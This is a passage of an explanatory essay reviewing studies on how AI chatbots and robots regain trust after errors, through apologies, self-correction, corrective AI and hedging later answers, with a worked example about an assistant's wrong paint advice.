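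Participants also chose between a bare apology, one that explained the mistake and an empathic one that acknowledged its effect on the user. They generally preferred the explanation, but favoured the empathic apology after the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. The researchers did not measure whether the apologies restored trust. In every conversation, the chatbot also corrected its mistake and the fictional user was satisfied, though real users may not be.

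An honest explanation can give people reason to trust an assistant less. The chatbot explained its invented citation by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. That means its next citation would be unchecked too. By contrast, a delivery robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) blamed its mistake on smudged cameras and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. That explanation, if true, gives people a reason to expect fewer mistakes.

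### Who corrects the mistake

An assistant that corrects its own mistake may keep more trust than one corrected by someone else. Sen and Lee tested this in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o for small talk. They recruited 120 people but, judging by their statistics, analysed data from 102. Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot presented as an expert.

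Corrections from Drew itself, a webpage and an expert chatbot reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.76 after the webpage and 4.79 after the expert chatbot. Drew's expertise ratings followed the same pattern. One participant in the expert group decided that Drew had acted friendly to hide that it wanted to lie. Another, in the self-correction group, said that Drew's willingness to check its statements made it seem more honest.

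Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end and had no group without an error, so their results show only that self-correction did less damage than the alternatives. Self-correction also requires the assistant to discover its mistake. The renovator's assistant would have to realize that its paint advice was wrong, ideally before she opened the tin.

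An AI can also correct a person's mistake instead of its own. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some groups, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The table shows how likely they were to use the adviser again, on a seven-point scale.

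| How the adviser's work was checked | No error | Corrected error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule book, no AI** | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| **AI, at the adviser's request** | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| **AI, automatically** | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The corrected errors still lowered trust in the adviser. Trust seemed to fall less with AI help, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Catching the errors did not detectably increase trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the AI did not indicate how certain it was.

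The adviser who used the rule book corrected their own mistake, as Drew did, but appeared to lose the most trust. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared the adviser with one who made no mistake, while Sen and Lee compared different ways of correcting a mistake. Self-correction can be better than correction by someone else and still be much worse than getting the answer right.

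### Repairs that wear out

Apologies lose credibility if the errors continue. In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants and the robot made three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). None of the four responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

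The robot kept failing, so people were right not to regain full confidence in its ability. Its promises had also proved false, which gave them reason to doubt its integrity. As *When Robots Say No* points out, trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that words can't make up for continuing errors, but weaker evidence that trust would stay low if the errors stopped.

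Verbal repairs have had little effect even across a wider range of experiments. Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies of robots, with 3,763 participants, that compared repairs with no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that the overall benefit was statistically significant but very small. Apologies and explanations worked best. The much larger effect of the update message may come from its claim that the AI itself had changed, which most apologies don't make.

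### Hedging more after an error

If a confident error makes an assistant seem too sure of itself, it could try to restore trust by hedging its later answers. Pareek and colleagues, Sen and Lee, and Esterwood and Robert tested responses to a past mistake, but not this kind of change to later answers. The other evidence is indirect. Human advisers kept more credibility after errors they had hedged, but a hedge on a later answer comes too late to warn people about the earlier error. In the road-salting game, people who had started with poor forecasts did not trust the forecasts significantly more if they could see the chance of freezing. Those people had seen that figure from the beginning, so the game did not test adding a hedge after trust had fallen.

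The learning model from the dots experiment suggests that extra hedging would at first reduce reliance further. In the earlier worked example, a person who had just seen a confident error believed the next answer much less if the AI stated 50% confidence instead of 90%. The user's extra caution is useful if the next answer is doubtful. Otherwise, she rejects or checks answers she could have accepted.

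Whether an assistant should hedge more after an error depends on whether it was overconfident. Even a well-calibrated assistant makes some confident errors, and if it became more hesitant after each one, it would be overreacting, just as a user might. But if unhedged answers that imply 90% accuracy are right only 70% of the time, more hedging would correct a real fault and count as better performance.

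The greatest risk is that the assistant starts to hedge everything. Suppose it does so after the paint peels, and gets sixteen of its next twenty answers right, the same as in the first twenty.

| | Hedges six answers | Hedges all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedged answers that are right** | 50% | 80% |
| **Unhedged answers that are right** | 93% | – |
| **Errors found by checking six hedged answers** | 3 | 1.2 on average |
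| **Confident errors** | 1 | 0 |

The confident error has disappeared, but the renovator is worse off because a hedge no longer helps her choose which answers to check. She would now have to check fifteen answers to find three errors on average, while six were enough before. A developer who counted only confident errors would mistake this for a great improvement.

She would also learn that hedged answers are usually right, and might then ignore a hedge on an answer about wiring. This may already have happened in the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, where hedges were common and had little effect.

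A narrower repair would be for the assistant to hedge more only on the kind of question it got wrong. Suppose four of its fourteen unhedged answers were about paint, including the wrong one. If it had hedged those four as well, she would have had ten hedged answers, four of them wrong, and ten unhedged answers, all correct. She would have found every error by checking four more answers than before. This works only if the assistant is less reliable about paint. One wrong answer isn't enough to show that, but a developer could find out by testing the assistant on a few hundred questions about paint.
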